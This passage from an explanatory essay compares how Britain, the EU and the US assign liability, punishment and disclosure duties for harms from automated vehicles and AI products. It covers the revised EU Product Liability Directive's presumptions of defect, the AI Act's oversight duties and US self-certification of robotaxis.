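A driverless service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the authority should issue the permits itself. The committee was unconvinced that safety results from US cities would apply on London's more complex roads. Its doubt is reasonable, and trials with published results would be the best way to resolve it.

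### Europe's rules for defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive concerns compensation. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A car sold before then generally stays under the 1985 rules, even if it crashes in 2030.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps strict liability, under which an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. It mainly changes the rules on software and proof.

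Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that this includes developers of AI systems. A manufacturer remains liable for defects its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. The old exemption for defects that arise after supply made little sense for a pump or a car whose software keeps changing.

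Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The volunteers who publish insulin-dosing code would therefore not face these claims, but a company that built the code into a product it sold would.

### Proving a defect nobody can see

A victim has to prove a defect, which is hard when the network is opaque. The directive addresses this difficulty in stages. Suppose an automated delivery van in Belgium hits a cyclist while turning.

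1. The cyclist presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a video of the van crossing her lane.
2. On her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can require the company to present the material in an understandable form.
3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the van was defective.
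4. If the company discloses everything and the cause is still excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity, the cyclist has to show only that a defect was likely. The court then presumes it. The same applies to the causal link.
5. The company can try to disprove what the court has presumed.

The third stage would have mattered in the Benavides case, where the judge found too little evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the crash data. Under the directive, a claimant in that position would not have to prove intent. A company that lost or overlooked data it was ordered to produce could face a presumption that its product was defective, which gives it a strong reason to keep good records.

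At the fourth stage, the network remains just as hard to understand, but nobody has to discover why it misjudged the cyclist. If similar vans had turned into other cyclists in the same way, that pattern might be enough to make a defect likely. The directive thus shifts the burden of opacity from the victim to the company that chose an opaque design, which helps the victim much more than a heat map would.

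The presumption's effect will vary by country. German courts ordinarily require a judge to be convinced of a fact, so accepting that a defect was merely likely is a large concession. In Ireland, a claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little.

During the negotiations, industry groups objected that these rules nearly reverse the burden of proof. They argued that almost any AI product is technically complex and that "excessive difficulties" is a vague test. They also feared that claimants would use disclosure to obtain trade secrets or to press for settlements. The objection about the burden of proof has some merit at the fifth stage, because a company that cannot explain its own network may be unable to prove that the network was sound. The company could then lose a case over a safe product because the product is complex.

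Still, a claimant who points to complexity must also show that a defect or causal link was likely. The presumptions also depart less from earlier law than the objection suggests. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 judgment in which the EU's highest court held that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. Two years later, in a case about a vaccine, the court allowed national courts to infer both defect and cause from serious, specific and consistent evidence. The 2015 reasoning suits automated vehicles even better, because every car in a fleet may run the same software.

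The directive covers defective products, so it does little for someone harmed by careless use of a sound one, for example when a hospital uses a screening system on patients its maker had excluded. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, through disclosure and a presumption linking a defendant's fault to what the system did. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over careless use remain under national law, where a victim may find it much harder to get the records.

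### The AI Act's duties, and the vehicles outside them

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems and the organisations using them before any harm occurs. Such a system must record events automatically while it operates, and the organisation using it must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The developer must design the system so that a human supervisor can understand its limits, reject its output and stop it.

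Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The trials with clinicians, including some trained in AI, suggest that this awareness does little to prevent over-reliance.

The Act also gives people a limited right to an explanation. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most uses listed in the Act, including software that sorts patients in an emergency department, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The wearer of an insulin pump, for example, could not use this right to ask why it gave a particular dose.

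None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, most of the duties would not apply to cars. The AI Act leaves road vehicles and aircraft to their own safety laws, and the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. There is a good reason for this: vehicles already need approval before sale, and two overlapping systems could contradict each other. But it means the AI Act gives a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi no direct right to an explanation.

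### America's self-certified cars

In Britain and the EU, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before a company can sell it in large numbers. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can test, investigate or seek a recall afterwards.

Those standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not whether software can recognise a stopped school bus. A car's certificate can therefore be truthful even if the car drives itself badly. States such as California use their own permits to control who may run driverless cars.

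A company whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals can certify the vehicle itself or seek an exemption from some of the standards. Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab. Federal regulators have been investigating the car since September 2026, which does not mean they have found anything wrong with it. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, also certified its vehicle at first, which led to a long federal inquiry. It then sought an exemption, and in August 2025 NHTSA granted one for demonstration rides and closed the inquiry.

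Self-certification is faster than an exemption and leaves no doubt that the manufacturer is responsible for the claim, but an exemption lets the agency set conditions before the vehicles spread. An exemption seems better for an unusual design, because if a regulator finds a problem only after thousands of cars are on the road, the company and its customers have strong reasons to resist a remedy.

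### Who pays, who can be punished and who must disclose

| Question | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The insurer first, which can then recover from whoever was at fault | The manufacturer, if the product was defective; national traffic and insurance law also applies | Whoever is liable under state law, often in shares set by a jury |
| Who can be punished? | The self-driving entity and operator, people who mislead the regulator, and users for their own conduct | Companies that break the AI Act, once its duties start; otherwise national law decides | Companies that break federal safety or reporting rules, and drivers under state law |
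| Who must disclose? | Companies, to the regulator and inspectors | The defendant, to the claimant, by court order | Companies, to NHTSA after certain crashes and to plaintiffs in a lawsuit |

Britain's arrangement should be best for victims, because they do not have to wait while companies argue about the cause. Naibel Benavides Leon's family waited more than six years for a verdict. The European directive still requires a lawsuit but makes it easier to win. American plaintiffs have broad rights to evidence and can win far larger sums, including punitive damages, but the result depends much more on the state, the lawyers and the jury.

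The British Act punishes dishonesty more harshly than bad engineering. A manager who hides a known fault can go to prison. If the company reports the same fault honestly and releases the car anyway, the Act provides for fines and suspension, though the general criminal law might still apply. This is defensible, since harsh penalties for honest mistakes would encourage people to conceal them. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would blame the manager who releases an unpredictable car, and none of the three systems makes that decision a specific crime.

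Britain's disclosure rules help officials correct problems across a fleet, while Europe's help an injured person win a claim. A country could easily have both. The American rules come closest to combining them, but the Cruise and Benavides cases show how much those rules depend on a company's willingness to search its own records and report what it finds.

No regime sets a number for how safe an automated vehicle must be. Officials decide what is safe enough under the "careful and competent" standard, judges decide under the European test of the safety people are entitled to expect, and juries decide under the American consumer-expectations test. None of these regimes requires a manufacturer to be able to explain why its network made a particular decision. A company could keep complete logs, hand them over and compensate the victim, and its engineers might still not know why the software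 classified a pedestrian as a road sign.

These laws also do little about driver assistance. Britain will at least restrict how companies describe it, but a driver who understands the description can still stop paying attention. From 7 January 2027, companies may not call a vehicle "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" in marketing aimed at users unless the government has recognised it as able to drive itself, according to Simmons & Simmons. "Autopilot" is not among the protected terms, although a wider offence of misleading users could cover how a company presents it.
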